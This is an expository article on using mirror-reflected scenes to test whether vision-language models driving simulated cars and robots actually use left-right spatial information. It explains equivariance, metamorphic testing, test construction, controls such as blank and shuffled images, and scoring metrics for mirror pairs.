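# Equivariance under mirror reflection as a test of spatial reasoning in vision-language models

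## What should change when a scene is mirrored

A system that makes decisions from images is equivariant under mirror reflection if mirroring a scene also mirrors its decision. A swerve to the left becomes a swerve to the right, while a decision to brake stays the same. Researchers use this property to test whether a model takes account of where things are in an image, or only of what is present.

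Most of the models tested here are vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text and produce text. Usually, an image encoder converts the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these together with the prompt to generate a reply. This design is not specific to driving. The same VLM can caption a photograph, answer a question about a medical scan or choose a driving manoeuvre, depending on the prompt.

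An engineer can use such a model as a driver by writing a prompt that explains the situation and lists the permitted actions, attaching a camera frame, and passing the reply to a program that turns the chosen action into a command. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated car and a simulated drone in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*. The permitted actions were the directional actions LEFT and RIGHT, plus STRAIGHT, SLOW and STOP. The models were zero-shot, meaning they had no extra training for the task. A vision-language-action model (VLA), by contrast, is a VLM trained further to output the movements of a robot or vehicle.

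A controller of this kind can finish its route without using the camera, since a simulator may reward cautious habits as much as perception. Mirroring the scene is one way to distinguish habit from perception. In the highway study, de Curtò and colleagues found that models able to recognise a hazard ahead still did not consistently swap LEFT and RIGHT when the scene was mirrored.

### One road, seen twice

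A motorway has three lanes, all running the same way, and drivers may legally pass on either side. The model's car is in the middle lane. A slow car is 12 metres ahead of it, too close for braking alone to prevent a collision. A lorry blocks the right lane and the left lane is free, so the correct action is LEFT.

Each object's position can be written as (x, y), where x is metres ahead of the model's car and y is metres to its left. The slow car is at (12, 0), the lorry at (4, −3.5), and the gap in the left lane at (4, 3.5). Reflecting the scene across the line of travel changes only the sign of y. The slow car stays at (12, 0), the lorry moves to (4, 3.5), and the gap moves to (4, −3.5), which is on the right. All distances stay the same, so the slow car is still 12 metres away and the lorry is still √(4² + 3.5²), or about 5.3, metres away. Engineers call the direction of travel longitudinal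 and the direction across it lateral, so reflection reverses only the lateral layout.

The same operation works for any mirror line. Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, a paper on training simulated robots, write it as a matrix,

R = I − 2uuᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every position as it is, and u is an arrow of length one at right angles to the mirror line. For the motorway u is (0, 1), and R turns (x, y) into (x, −y). They also work out what happens to quantities other than position. A velocity or a force transforms as a position does, so a car drifting left at some forward speed now drifts right at the same forward speed. Rotation seen from above reverses, clockwise becoming anticlockwise. Time and temperature stay as they were.

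### The answer map

The motorway and its reflection form a mirror pair. A tester shows the model each picture separately, with the same prompt, so that the first reply cannot influence the second. The answer map is the rule for how the correct answer changes when the scene is reflected, and it depends on the question.

| Question | Original road | Reflected road | Answer map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard ahead? | yes | yes | changes nothing |
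| How far away is the slow car? | 12 m | 12 m | changes nothing |
| Which side lane is free? | left | right | exchanges left and right |
| Which action should the car take? | LEFT | RIGHT | exchanges LEFT and RIGHT, keeps STRAIGHT, SLOW and STOP |

One formula covers all four rows:

f(gx) = h(f(x)).

A model f is equivariant if f(gx) = h(f(x)) for every scene x, where g is the reflection and h is the answer map. The left-hand side is the model's answer about the reflected scene. The right-hand side is its answer about the original scene, converted by h. In the motorway example, f(x) is LEFT and h converts LEFT into RIGHT, so f(gx) must be RIGHT. Invariance is the case in which h changes nothing, so f(gx) = f(x) and the output stays the same when the input is transformed.

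Reflecting a scene twice restores it, so applying the answer map twice must restore the original answer, as swapping LEFT and RIGHT twice does. The tester can therefore treat either picture as the original.

Whether a model should be invariant or equivariant under reflection depends on its task. An ordinary image classifier should be invariant, because a flipped photograph of a shark is still a photograph of a shark. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) describes a classifier from PyTorch's model collection that correctly labelled a picture as a white shark but labelled its horizontal flip as a washbasin. The paper contrasts this with a program that also draws a box around each object. When the image is flipped, the label should stay the same and the box should move to coordinates that can be calculated from the image's width. Similarly, part of a driving model's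 output should stay the same under reflection and part should change, so training the model to ignore left-right flips altogether would make it steer badly.

### From the hazard to the swerve

Mirroring the scene preserves the distance to the slow car and the closing speed. Whether the car is a hazard depends on both, so the hazard judgement must stay the same. The free lane changes sides, and the steering choice must change sides too because it depends on which lane is free.

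That is the whole argument in its informal version, and a sceptic could fairly object that it takes something for granted, namely that RIGHT on the reflected road is exactly as good as LEFT on the original. Zhen and colleagues prove a result that fills the gap. They describe a task as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of sequential choice: a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of ending up in state s′ afterwards. Their proof needs two conditions. Mirrored actions in mirrored states must earn the same rewards,

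r(s, a) = r(gs, ga),

and must lead to mirrored outcomes with the same probabilities,

P(s′ | s, a) = P(gs′ | gs, ga).

(They use the one letter g for what reflection does to states and to actions; for actions it is the h of the formula above.) It then follows that

Q*(s, a) = Q*(gs, ga),

where Q*(s, a) is the greatest total reward that a driver can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards usually counting for less. The reason is intuitive enough. Any plan that starts on the original road has a mirrored plan that starts on the reflected road, and the two collect the same rewards with the same probabilities, so neither road can offer more than the other.

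In the motorway example, LEFT is the single best action, so Q*(s, LEFT) is larger than the value of each of the other four actions. Reflecting the road swaps the values of LEFT and RIGHT and leaves the other three unchanged. Q*(gs, RIGHT) therefore equals Q*(s, LEFT) and is the largest value, so RIGHT is the single best action on the reflected road. This result follows from the two conditions and from the original road having only one best action.

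Both assumptions are necessary. *Reflex* proves that *some* optimal policy is equivariant, but when actions tie, other optimal policies may not be. If both side lanes were free and equally good, a driver who always went left would be driving optimally but would violate the formula, so a tester has to exclude such scenes. The conditions on rewards and outcomes can also fail, for example because of traffic law. *MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) applies a flip check to cars that keep to a lane but rules it out for overtaking, which drivers can usually do from one side only. This is why the example needed a motorway where passing is allowed on both sides.

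Where the conditions hold, the same reasoning applies to tasks that don't involve roads. *Reflex* uses the textbook problem of a cart that must keep a pole upright. If the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the cart's velocity are all reversed, the right force on the cart reverses too. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) uses the same problem, and the same equality of optimal values, to let a learning program treat the two situations as one. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) describes a robot that starts with a ball in its left hand. If a certain left-handed throw is optimal, the mirrored throw is optimal when the ball starts in the right hand, provided that every state involved has a mirror image.

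Now suppose that a VLM reports a hazard on both roads and answers LEFT both times. It avoids the collision on the original road but steers into the lorry on the reflected one. Both hazard reports are correct, but to make them a model needs only the slow car's distance and the fact that it is in the same lane. "In the same lane" means that y is close to zero, which remains true when y changes sign. The hazard judgement therefore depends on the size of y but not its sign, whereas the choice between LEFT and RIGHT depends on the sign. A model that gets the first right and the second wrong has recognised the danger without using which side things are on.

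The two replies show that the lorry's side did not determine the answer as it should have. They do not show whether the model lost that information at once or kept it internally but did not use it when choosing a word. They do rule out the possibility that the model merely has the words "left" and "right" swapped. A model that consistently confused them would answer RIGHT on the first road and LEFT on the second. Both answers would be dangerously wrong, but the answer would still change when the scene was mirrored.

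### Checking answers without knowing them

Marking a driver's decisions normally requires an answer key. Making one takes a lot of work, because somebody has to look at each frame and decide what a good driver would do, and good drivers differ. A mirror pair can reveal some errors without a key. If the scene has one best action, the correct replies to the scene and its mirror image must be related by the answer map. If the two replies are not related this way, at least one is wrong, though the tester can't tell from this which one or what the right action was.

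A mirror test can reveal a model's errors, but passing it does not show that the model drives well. Ahuja and colleagues point out that when two outputs conflict, neither is guaranteed to be right. When they agree, both may still be wrong, as with the model that mixes up its words.

Software engineers had this idea long before there were VLMs. Many programs have no practical test oracle, which is a means of deciding whether an output is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test programs without one. When a program gives an answer that looks correct, the tester uses that answer to construct a second input whose output should have a known relation to the first output. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route of length 34 is the shortest,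 but the tester can swap the start and end points and run the program again. The route may differ, since two routes can tie, but if its length is not 34, the program has a bug.

As with overtaking, the example has a caveat. Chen and his co-authors note that the check is invalid on a directed graph, where links run in one direction only. In a town with one-way streets, for instance, the route back can be longer than the route out. Testers now call a relation between outputs a metamorphic relation, and it is only as reliable as the knowledge of the subject it expresses.

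The shortest-distance check tests invariance. The same 1998 report includes another invariance check, for a program that solves systems of linear equations. Swapping two of the equations should not change the solution. The report also includes a check that swaps two columns of coefficients. This swaps two unknowns, so the corresponding entries of the solution should swap too. That check has the same structure as the exchange of LEFT and RIGHT.

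Almost two decades later, researchers applied the method to self-driving cars, mainly in its invariant form. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, a tool for testing neural networks that take a camera image and output a steering angle. They tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public contest run by the online school Udacity. They reasoned that nobody can write down the correct angle for every possible image, but that the angle should hardly change if it starts to rain. They altered road images in nine ways (brightness, contrast, translation, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain) but did not mirror them.

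DeepTest found thousands of errors, though its comparison still relied partly on an answer key. A car can tolerate small variations in steering, so Tian and colleagues allowed a margin, which they set using human steering labels. The squared error on an altered image could be at most a chosen multiple of the network's average squared error on the originals. The flagged images do seem to have been real failures, since their average squared error was 0.41, compared with 0.035 for the unaltered versions.

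DeepTest reported errors only for alterations, such as small rotations and rain, that should leave the correct steering angle roughly unchanged. Rotating an image by 30 degrees may change the correct angle by an amount that depends on what is in the picture, and DeepTest had no rule for calculating that amount. Reflection changes the correct answer a great deal, but by a rule known in advance, a case that DeepTest's filter did not provide for.

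Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, came closer to the general case in their definition of a metamorphic relation. It uses one function to transform the input and another to transform the output, which is equivalent to f(gx) = h(f(x)). They illustrate it with the sine function. Since sin(−x) = −sin(x), a program that computes sines should reverse the sign of its output when the input changes sign. Since sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), it should return the same output when the input moves by a full turn. The first is equivariance with an h that changes the output, and the second is invariance. Their driving experiments tested only invariance. They used a generative network to repaint sunny footage as heavy snow or hard rain, and counted a fault whenever the steering angle changed by more than a set margin.

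Checks for an unchanged output have a blind spot that matters a good deal for VLMs. A controller that ignores its camera passes all of them. If it steers five degrees left whatever the picture, it steers five degrees left in snow, in fog and at night, and its consistency is perfect. Flip the picture, and the required answer becomes five degrees right, which this controller never gives. (One that always drives straight ahead, or always answers SLOW, still escapes.)

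Ayerdi and colleagues use the flip alongside four relations of the older type. Their system, MarMot, runs while the vehicle is moving. It alters a copy of each camera frame, runs the copy through the same steering network, and treats disagreement between the outputs as a sign that the network is no longer reliable. Lower brightness, higher contrast, added noise and blur should leave the steering angle about the same. A horizontal flip should negate it, so the warning score for that relation is the absolute value of the sum of the two angles, which is zero when they are exact opposites. The flip relation comes from earlier work, as they acknowledge, and it assumes that the camera is in the middle of the vehicle. They concluded that the flip alone was enough to monitor a small physical rover that followed a track of coloured tape. For a simulated car they preferred contrast and noise, so a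 relation that suits one vehicle may not suit another.

Others have since used mirroring for related tasks. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) uses it to test programs that predict where people will walk, again without needing to know where they actually walked. It mirrors simplified maps of the scene, partly because mirroring a real photograph would reverse text such as the word "Slow" painted on the street.

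Tests of driving systems, though, still often expect the output to stay the same. The three relations in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) alter the background, add snow or narrow the lane, and in each the steering should stay close to the original. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2025) has a rule that a car should slow down at night, but a group of its other relations keep the steering fixed while the size or speed of the vehicles varies. *AutoMT* (2025), which uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules, does include cases in which the car must turn left or right and the steering must fall within a range on the expected side. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) extends metamorphic testing to VLAs, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of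 Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) systematically surveys its combination with language models.

The comparison is simpler for a VLM that names one of five actions than for the steering networks, which output angles. The angles predicted for a scene and its reflection are almost never exact opposites, so someone has to set a tolerance. Named actions don't need one. If the model answers LEFT for the original road, it passes only if it answers RIGHT for the reflected one.

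## How a mirror test is built

This pass mark is fair only if RIGHT is the correct answer for the reflected picture, and most of the work in building a mirror test goes into ensuring that it is. The tester chooses scenes, chooses the line to reflect them across and writes the answer map. The tester then removes scenes where the map is wrong, fixes the prompt and adds controls. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a failure of the model.

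### Choosing the scenes

De Curtò and colleagues took still frames from four situations (light traffic, dense traffic, a merge and a blocked lane) in highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. They used sets of 144 and 288 frames. They could not compare mirrored pairs this way if the model were driving, because its actions would affect which frames come next. If it braked on the original road and swerved on the reflected one, the frames from the two drives would soon stop being mirror images of each other.

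A scene tests the exchange of LEFT and RIGHT only if the correct answer is one of them. On an empty road the correct answer is STRAIGHT, which the answer map leaves unchanged, so a model can pass without using the image. De Curtò and colleagues therefore report how many directional answers each model gave. Scenes that call for a direction can be scarce, and the simple program they used to check the task answered LEFT or RIGHT on only ten of 288 mirror pairs. A tester interested mainly in steering would do better to build scenes like the motorway example, with a car too close to brake for and only one free lane.

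With photographs, the tester can start from existing questions. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) selected questions whose correct answer was left or right, flipped each photograph and swapped the answer. They then kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly both times, because they wanted to trace how information travels through a model when it succeeds. In a mirror test, the same filter would guarantee a perfect score by removing every pair in which the model made a mistake.

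### Choosing the mirror line

In the view from a camera behind the windscreen, the road narrows towards the middle of the picture as it runs away from the viewer, and the driver's left is the picture's left. The mirror line runs up the middle of the image, so the test needs a horizontal flip, which swaps the left and right halves, rather than a vertical flip, which would put the road above the sky.

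When the same road is seen from above, with traffic moving from left to right across the picture, the driver's left-hand lane is towards the top and the right-hand lane towards the bottom. The vertical flip is therefore the one that exchanges the driver's left and right. Highway-env draws its roads this way, so de Curtò and colleagues used a vertical flip.

The motorway example shows what goes wrong otherwise. By default, according to Farama's *Highway*, a page of the simulator's official documentation, a frame is 600 pixels wide and 150 high, at a scale of 5.5. The model's car sits 30% of the way across and halfway down. Taking the scale as pixels per metre, and counting pixels across and then down from the top left corner, the three vehicles have these positions:

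| Vehicle | Original frame | After a vertical flip | After a horizontal flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's car | (180, 75) | (180, 75) | (420, 75) |
| Slow car | (246, 75) | (246, 75) | (354, 75) |
| Lorry | (202, 94) | (202, 56) | (398, 94) |

The vertical flip moves only the lorry, from the right lane to the left. The horizontal flip puts the slow car to the left of the model's car on the screen. If traffic still runs to the right, the slow car is now behind and is no longer a hazard. The lorry stays in the lower lane, which is still the right-hand one, so a model that answered LEFT to the first picture would have no reason to answer RIGHT to this one.

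A horizontal flip also reverses the traffic, and for a driver facing left the lower lane is on the left. This flip is the same as a vertical flip followed by a half turn, and turning a map round does not change which side of the road anything is on. But the model would then have to notice that the traffic runs the other way, and if the prompt says that traffic runs to the right, the prompt is now false. A wrong answer could come from either problem, and the tester could not tell which.

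### Writing the answer map

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*, give a definition that works well as a checklist. A test operation has three parts: a rule g that transforms the input, an answer map h, and a set S of inputs to which the operation applies. The parts must satisfy

a\*(gx) = h(a\*(x)) for every x in S,

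where a\*(x) is the correct answer to x. This is the equivariance formula with the correct answer in place of the model's. If it fails for some scene, a perfect model would fail the test on that scene. Liu and colleagues also require the map to be one-to-one, so that two different answers never become the same answer.

The map has to cover every reply the model can give. This is easy when the model names one of five actions, but harder when it writes free text. Salazar and colleagues had to group phrases such as "left of" and "at the left side of" as one direction. In a multiple-choice question, the map applies to the words of the options, not their letters. If option A is "left" and option B is "right", a correct answer of A becomes B when the picture is flipped, unless the tester has also reordered the options.

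Liu and colleagues had a VLM propose its own test operations. Only 53% of its first proposals had a correct answer map, and training raised this to 88%. Their automatic checker catches the crudest errors, such as a left-right flip whose map leaves "left" and "right" unchanged. As they acknowledge, though, it can only confirm that a proposal runs and has the right form, but not that the map fits the meaning of the question.

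### Where the swap fails

Writing is the most familiar exception. *Visual Chirality* (2020) found that text in any language is a strong clue that a photograph has been flipped, as are watches, shirt collars and faces. Unlike a reversed collar, reversed text can affect the answer to a question such as which lane is free. After a flip, the letters on a KEEP LEFT sign are backward, but a model that can decipher them still reads "keep left", even though left and right have swapped in the scene. Arrows don't cause this problem, because a reflected left arrow points right. Liu and colleagues leave out questions that involve reading, along with other samples that only make sense one way round.

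Testers also add text and marks to the images. De Curtò and colleagues gave some of their models an enlarged frame with a legend, a ten-metre ruler, a mark identifying the model's car and a key to which lanes are left and right. If a tester draws such a key before flipping the picture, the word LEFT ends up backward and beside the right-hand lane. Testers can avoid this by flipping the bare frame before drawing the labels.

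Traffic law can also make the swapped answer wrong. The reflection of a two-way street in Britain shows cars driving on the right, which is dangerous there. If the prompt names the country, or the model can work it out from the number plates, the best action in the reflection may be to move back to the left. A one-way road avoids this problem. Overtaking rules may still favour one side, so the prompt can say that drivers may pass on either side.

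A simulator's reward can favor one side, which breaks the condition that mirrored actions earn equal rewards. Highway-env's default reward includes up to 0.1 for driving in the right-most lane, falling in equal steps to zero in the left-most, compared with up to 0.4 for speed and −1 for a collision. On a three-lane road, the lanes therefore earn 0, 0.05 and 0.1 from left to right. If a slow car blocks the middle lane and both side lanes are free, RIGHT earns more than LEFT on both the original road and its reflection, so the best possible driver answers RIGHT twice and fails the mirror test. Farama's code for a merging scenario has the same bonus and also subtracts 0.05 for changing lanes, but this penalty preserves the symmetry because it is the same in both directions.

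Setting the right-lane bonus to zero removes the difficulty. The bonus matters less for a zero-shot model, which never receives the reward and is given no reason to favour a lane unless the prompt mentions a preferred one. It does matter when someone trains a controller in the simulator or uses the reward to decide which action was correct.

Bodies are often lopsided. A robot whose only arm is on its right side may be able to reach a cup on the right of a table but not one on the left. Reflecting the table without the robot then turns a possible task into an impossible one. The tester can keep to objects within reach on both sides or, in a simulator, move the arm across as well. (MirrorDuo, a method for training robots on mirrored demonstrations, has to handle the same asymmetry.)

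With animals and people there may be no valid answer map. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that identify individual jaguars by their coats. The markings on a jaguar's left flank differ from those on its right, so a mirrored photograph shows an animal that does not exist. The study measured how similar 16 existing systems found a jaguar and its mirror image, with 1 meaning identical, and the averages ranged from 0.746 to 1.000. Lower scores are better here because a good identification program should distinguish the two pictures, whereas a program that only has to recognise a shark should score high. Medical scans have a similar problem, since the heart normally lies to the left. A tester should leave out any question whose answer depends on which side of the body an organ belongs on.

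### Scenes that are their own mirror image

Take the lorry off the motorway. Both side lanes are now free, and the only other vehicle is the slow car directly ahead. Reflecting this scene changes nothing, so gx = x. Substituting x for gx in the equivariance formula f(gx) = h(f(x)) gives

f(x) = h(f(x)).

The answer must be one that the answer map h does not change. This rules out LEFT and RIGHT, which h exchanges, and leaves STRAIGHT, SLOW and STOP. But the slow car is too close for braking to prevent a collision, so all three end in a crash, while either swerve would be safe. A policy that gives one fixed answer to each picture therefore cannot both satisfy the formula and avoid the crash. A network that outputs a steering angle has the same problem, because its answer map reverses the sign of the angle and the only angle this does not change is zero, which is straight ahead.

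Allowing the policy to choose at random solves this. Write π(a | x) for the probability of choosing action a in scene x. Equivariance then means that

π(h(a) | gx) = π(a | x)

for every action. When gx = x and a is LEFT, this becomes π(RIGHT | x) = π(LEFT | x). A driver who tosses a fair coin between the two swerves meets the condition and never hits the car. Zhen and colleagues' theorem, that some optimal policy is equivariant, survives as well, though the policy it promises has to be a random one here.

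To check for equal probabilities, the tester has to ask about each picture many times and count the replies, or read the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words. If the tester collects only one reply per picture, it is better to leave out self-mirrored scenes and any other scene with two equally good swerves.

Scenes that exactly match their own reflection are rare. Highway-env's default road has four lanes, so a car in any lane has more lanes on one side than on the other, and no frame is its own reflection while the car keeps to its lane. Nearly symmetric scenes are common. If the lanes on either side of the car are both open, a policy could satisfy the formula by always swerving towards the side with more lanes, but that isn't the only right answer. The tester should leave these scenes out too, or count either swerve as correct.

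### The prompt and the controls

Both pictures in a pair need the same prompt, with the actions listed in the same order. Otherwise, a changed answer might come from the wording rather than the reflection. Small changes in wording can have large effects. On questions about where an object was in a photograph, Salazar and colleagues measured 72.1% accuracy for the model Qwen3-VL-4B when the prompt listed the permitted answers, and 55.7% when it only asked for a single word. A result from one prompt therefore may not hold for others, and de Curtò and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a model from a single wording. The prompt should differ within a pair only when it mentions a side. If it says that the exit is on the left, the reflected version has to say right.

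Even with a well-made pair, a model can change or keep its answer for reasons unrelated to direction. Each control rules out one of these reasons.

| Control | What the tester does | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Replaces the scene with a plain grey rectangle | The answer came from what was in the picture |
| Shuffled image | Substitutes another frame from the same kind of scene | The answer came from this particular road |
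| Same image twice | Sends the original picture again | The answer changed because of the reflection |
| Text-only prompt | Sends the prompt with no image | The answer could not have come from the prompt alone |
| Positive control | Runs a simple program on the same pictures | The fault lay with the model, when it lay with the test |

A blank image helps identify a policy that ignores the image, since its answer stays the same when the road disappears. It also shows how well a model can score by guessing. When Salazar and colleagues used black images, Qwen3-VL-4B mostly scored around 25%, which is chance level with four possible answers. It scored 36.6% on questions about one set of everyday photographs, so some of those answers must have been easier to guess.

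Testing a model with a blank image can make it seem either less or more dependent on the image than it is. De Curtò and colleagues tried the test on an artificial policy that they knew was reading the pixels. On a set of mostly symmetrical frames, the policy changed its answer only 8.3% of the time when the picture went blank, which would suggest that it barely used the image. They therefore relied more on Cramér's V, which measures the association between the type of input and the action, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. It was 0.61 for this policy. The opposite error can occur when a model responds to a blank picture with something that isn't an action. One model gave unusable replies to 54 of 144 blank frames but only 1 of 144 real ones. Counting unusable replies as answers gave a V of 0.46, which made the model seem to use the image, but V was 0 among the usable replies.

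The text-only and blank-image controls can give opposite results, so one can't replace the other. SmolVLM, a small open model, chose the same action for a grey rectangle as for the real road on 90% of frames. With no image attached, it matched its real-road choice on fewer than 10%. Its answer depended on whether an image was present, and hardly at all on what the image showed. A tester who ran only the text-only control would have wrongly concluded that the model was responding to the road.

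A model may also distinguish a road from a blank grey frame but not from another road. Shuffled frames test for this. De Curtò and colleagues replaced the real frame with another from the same situation and, as a further check, with one from a different situation. MiniCPM-V-4.5, another open model, passed the blank control perfectly, never giving the same answer to a blank frame as to a real one. But its answer stayed the same 98.6% of the time when the replacement showed a road from a different situation.

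Sending the same picture twice measures how often a model's answer changes when its input does not. Hosted models can vary in their replies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make them repeatable. Kimi-K3, a hosted model, changed its answer on 79.2% of frames when the same picture was sent again and on 77.1% when the picture was replaced with a blank one. The second figure alone would suggest that the model depends strongly on the image, but it is 2.1 percentage points lower than the first, so there is no sign that blanking the picture had any effect. A mirror test also needs this control, because a model that picked LEFT or RIGHT at random would swap them on about half of all pairs.

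The positive control checks that the test itself works, so that its faults aren't blamed on the model. The frames might be too small to show the lanes, for example, or the tester might have flipped them the wrong way. De Curtò and colleagues wrote a program that measures distances from the colours in the image, without access to the simulator's records, and then applies fixed rules to choose an action. Its estimates of the distance to the car ahead were off by 9 centimetres on average, and its actions obeyed the answer map on every pair, so the pictures did contain the necessary information. But the program was made for this one simulator's drawings, so its success doesn't show that a general-purpose model should find that information easily. With only ten directional choices, its perfect record is also weaker evidence about steering than about distance.

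### Flipping the pixels or redrawing the scene

The tester can make the reflected picture by flipping the image file, or by changing the sign of each object's sideways position in the simulator and drawing the scene again. Velocities and headings have to be reflected as well.

Flipping works on any picture, including photographs of places that no simulator contains, and it needs no knowledge of where the objects are. But a flipped photograph differs slightly from any that a camera could have taken. Any writing in it is backward, and it can contain traces too faint for people to notice. A typical digital sensor records one colour at each pixel, in a repeating pattern, and software fills in the other colours. *Visual Chirality* reports that this step and JPEG compression can both leave marks that differ between an image and its flip. A model could in principle respond to those marks instead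 of to the layout. Salazar and colleagues reported similar accuracy on original and flipped photographs, which is some evidence that flipping does not make questions harder.

Redrawing produces a scene that could really have occurred, with readable signs and labels in the right places. It suits pictures containing things that should not flip, and researchers have also used it for rotated scenes. But it requires the full state of the simulation and can introduce unintended differences. If the simulator's sun always shines from the left, shadows fall on the same side in both versions, whereas flipping the image moves them to the other side.

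The drawing software can vary too. De Curtò and colleagues found that highway-env's frames looked different on different operating systems, although the simulated traffic was the same. To confirm that two computers had produced the same scenes, they compared the true distance to the car ahead in the 144 shared frames, and all of them matched. A similar check works for a redrawn reflection, where distances ahead should match and sideways positions should have opposite signs.

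The two methods should give almost the same picture for a plain view from above with no writing or shadows. They may give different pictures for a detailed street scene, and a tester with a simulator can use both. If a model swaps LEFT and RIGHT on the redrawn scenes but not on the flipped ones, the failure probably comes from something in the flipped images rather than from the model's grasp of direction.

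## How mirror tests are scored, and what a score can hide

Once the model has answered both pictures in every pair, the tester has to reduce a long list of replies to a few numbers. The simplest is action equivariance, the share of mirror pairs in which the two chosen actions obey the answer map:

AE = (1/N) Σ 1[f(gxᵢ) = h(f(xᵢ))].

N is the number of pairs, xᵢ is the original scene in pair i, and 1[…] is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. LEFT followed by RIGHT counts as a match, and so does SLOW followed by SLOW.

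Scene equivariance applies the same check to the model's description of the road. If d(x) is the description of scene x, and k is the answer map for descriptions, then

SE = (1/N) Σ 1[d(gxᵢ) = k(d(xᵢ))].

For the motorway, k keeps the distance to the slow car and changes which side lane is free. A model can score well on actions and badly on descriptions, because many descriptions lead to the same action. If it puts the slow car at 5 metres on one road and 9 metres on the reflection, it may still answer STOP to both, so its actions match even though its descriptions don't.

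The directional swap rate ignores scenes on which the model did not steer:

swap rate = (LEFT or RIGHT answers that became the opposite on the reflection) / n_dir,

where n_dir is the number of original scenes that the model answered with LEFT or RIGHT. The denominator depends on what the model did, not on which scenes called for steering. It also depends on which picture the tester treats as the original. If the model answers SLOW to the original and LEFT to the reflection, the pair drops out, but the same two answers in the opposite order count as a failed swap. Scoring every pair in both orders removes this quirk.

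Hazard reports need a different measure, because the correct report is the same for both pictures. Balanced accuracy is

BA = ½ (share of hazardous scenes judged correctly + share of safe scenes judged correctly).

If 80% of the roads are hazardous, a model that always reports a hazard is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + 0) = 0.5.

### One hundred mirror pairs

Suppose a test has 100 mirror pairs. In 20 of them the car has to steer, as in the motorway example. The left lane is free in ten of those originals, and the right lane is free in the other ten. In the remaining 80 pairs the correct action is SLOW. Four policies would score as follows, where joint correctness is the share of pairs with both answers correct.

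| Policy | Action equivariance | Directional swap rate | Joint correctness, all pairs | Joint correctness, steering pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always SLOW | 100/100 | no directional answers | 80/100 | 0/20 |
| Always LEFT | 0/100 | 0/100 | 0/100 | 0/20 |
| SLOW when correct, otherwise into the lorry | 100/100 | 20/20 | 80/100 | 0/20 |
| Always correct | 100/100 | 20/20 | 100/100 | 20/20 |

A policy that always answers SLOW has perfect action equivariance, because the answer map leaves SLOW unchanged. The policy that steers into the lorry also has a perfect swap rate. To hit the lorry every time, it must be tracking which side the lorry is on. Equivariance is therefore necessary for driving these roads correctly but not sufficient. Joint correctness does separate the correct policy from the others, but two of the dangerous policies still score 0.80 because of the 80 easy pairs, even though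 they score zero on the steering pairs.

A fifth policy is closer to the failure that mirror tests are meant to find. It answers SLOW correctly on the 80 easy pairs and swerves left on the other 20. Its swap rate is 0/20, but its action equivariance is 0.80, and would be 0.95 if only five of the hundred pairs required steering. Action equivariance can therefore depend more on which scenes the tester chooses than on how well the model handles direction. It can also be high because the model rarely steers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 0.872 in the highway study with a single directional answer.

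De Curtò and colleagues required an action equivariance of at least 0.75, but a model that always answered SLOW would meet that threshold. They therefore also required a model to use at least three actions and two directional ones, score at least 0.65 on scene equivariance, and reach a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75 when judging whether the car ahead was close.

### Correct and wrong answers within a pair

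With an answer key, the tester can see which side of a pair went wrong. Liu and colleagues sort pairs into four outcomes, CC, CW, WC and WW, where the first letter says whether the answer to the original was correct or wrong and the second does the same for the transformed version. Writing N_CC for the number of CC pairs, and so on, their measures are

- joint correctness, J = N_CC / N
- one-sided failure, U = (N_CW + N_WC) / N
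- failure on the reflection given success on the original, F = N_CW / (N_CC + N_CW).

They also report consistency, C, the share of pairs whose answers follow the answer map. When the answers are actions, C is the same as action equivariance.

F is the fraction of correctly answered originals for which the model gets the reflection wrong. The policy that always swerves left on steering roads has 80 CC pairs, ten CW and ten WC, so its F is 10/90, or 0.11. Its U is 0.20 because U also counts the ten pairs in which the model was wrong on the original but right on the reflection. F can be misleading by itself. The policy that steers into the lorry has 80 CC pairs and 20 WW pairs, so it gets a perfect F of 0 despite being wrong on both the original and the reflection in 20 pairs.

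When answers are exact and the answer map is one-to-one, two correct answers always match, and a correct answer never matches a wrong one. It follows that

C = J + (share of pairs that match but are wrong).

Two wrong answers may or may not match. On a pair that calls for LEFT and RIGHT, the answers SLOW and LEFT are both wrong and do not match. If "left" and "right" are the only possible answers, two wrong answers always match. The formula can fail for numerical answers with a tolerance. For example, if the tester accepts anything within two metres of 12, then 11 and 13 are both correct but do not match.

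Liu and colleagues prove that consistency (C) sets a lower limit on the error rate. Each mismatched pair has at least one wrong answer, so at least (1 − C)/2 of all answers are wrong. For the policy that always swerves left, C is 0.80 and the limit is 10%, which equals its error rate (20 wrong answers out of 200). Consistency sets no upper limit on the error rate.

Consistent but wrong answers are common. Before extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was consistent on 61.4% of pairs, but both answers were correct on only 24.1%, so most of its consistent pairs were wrong. The pairs include rewordings as well as flips, so these figures are not for reflection alone. After the model was trained with a reward for agreement that did not require correctness, consistency rose to 81.1%, and 42.7% of all pairs were consistent and wrong.

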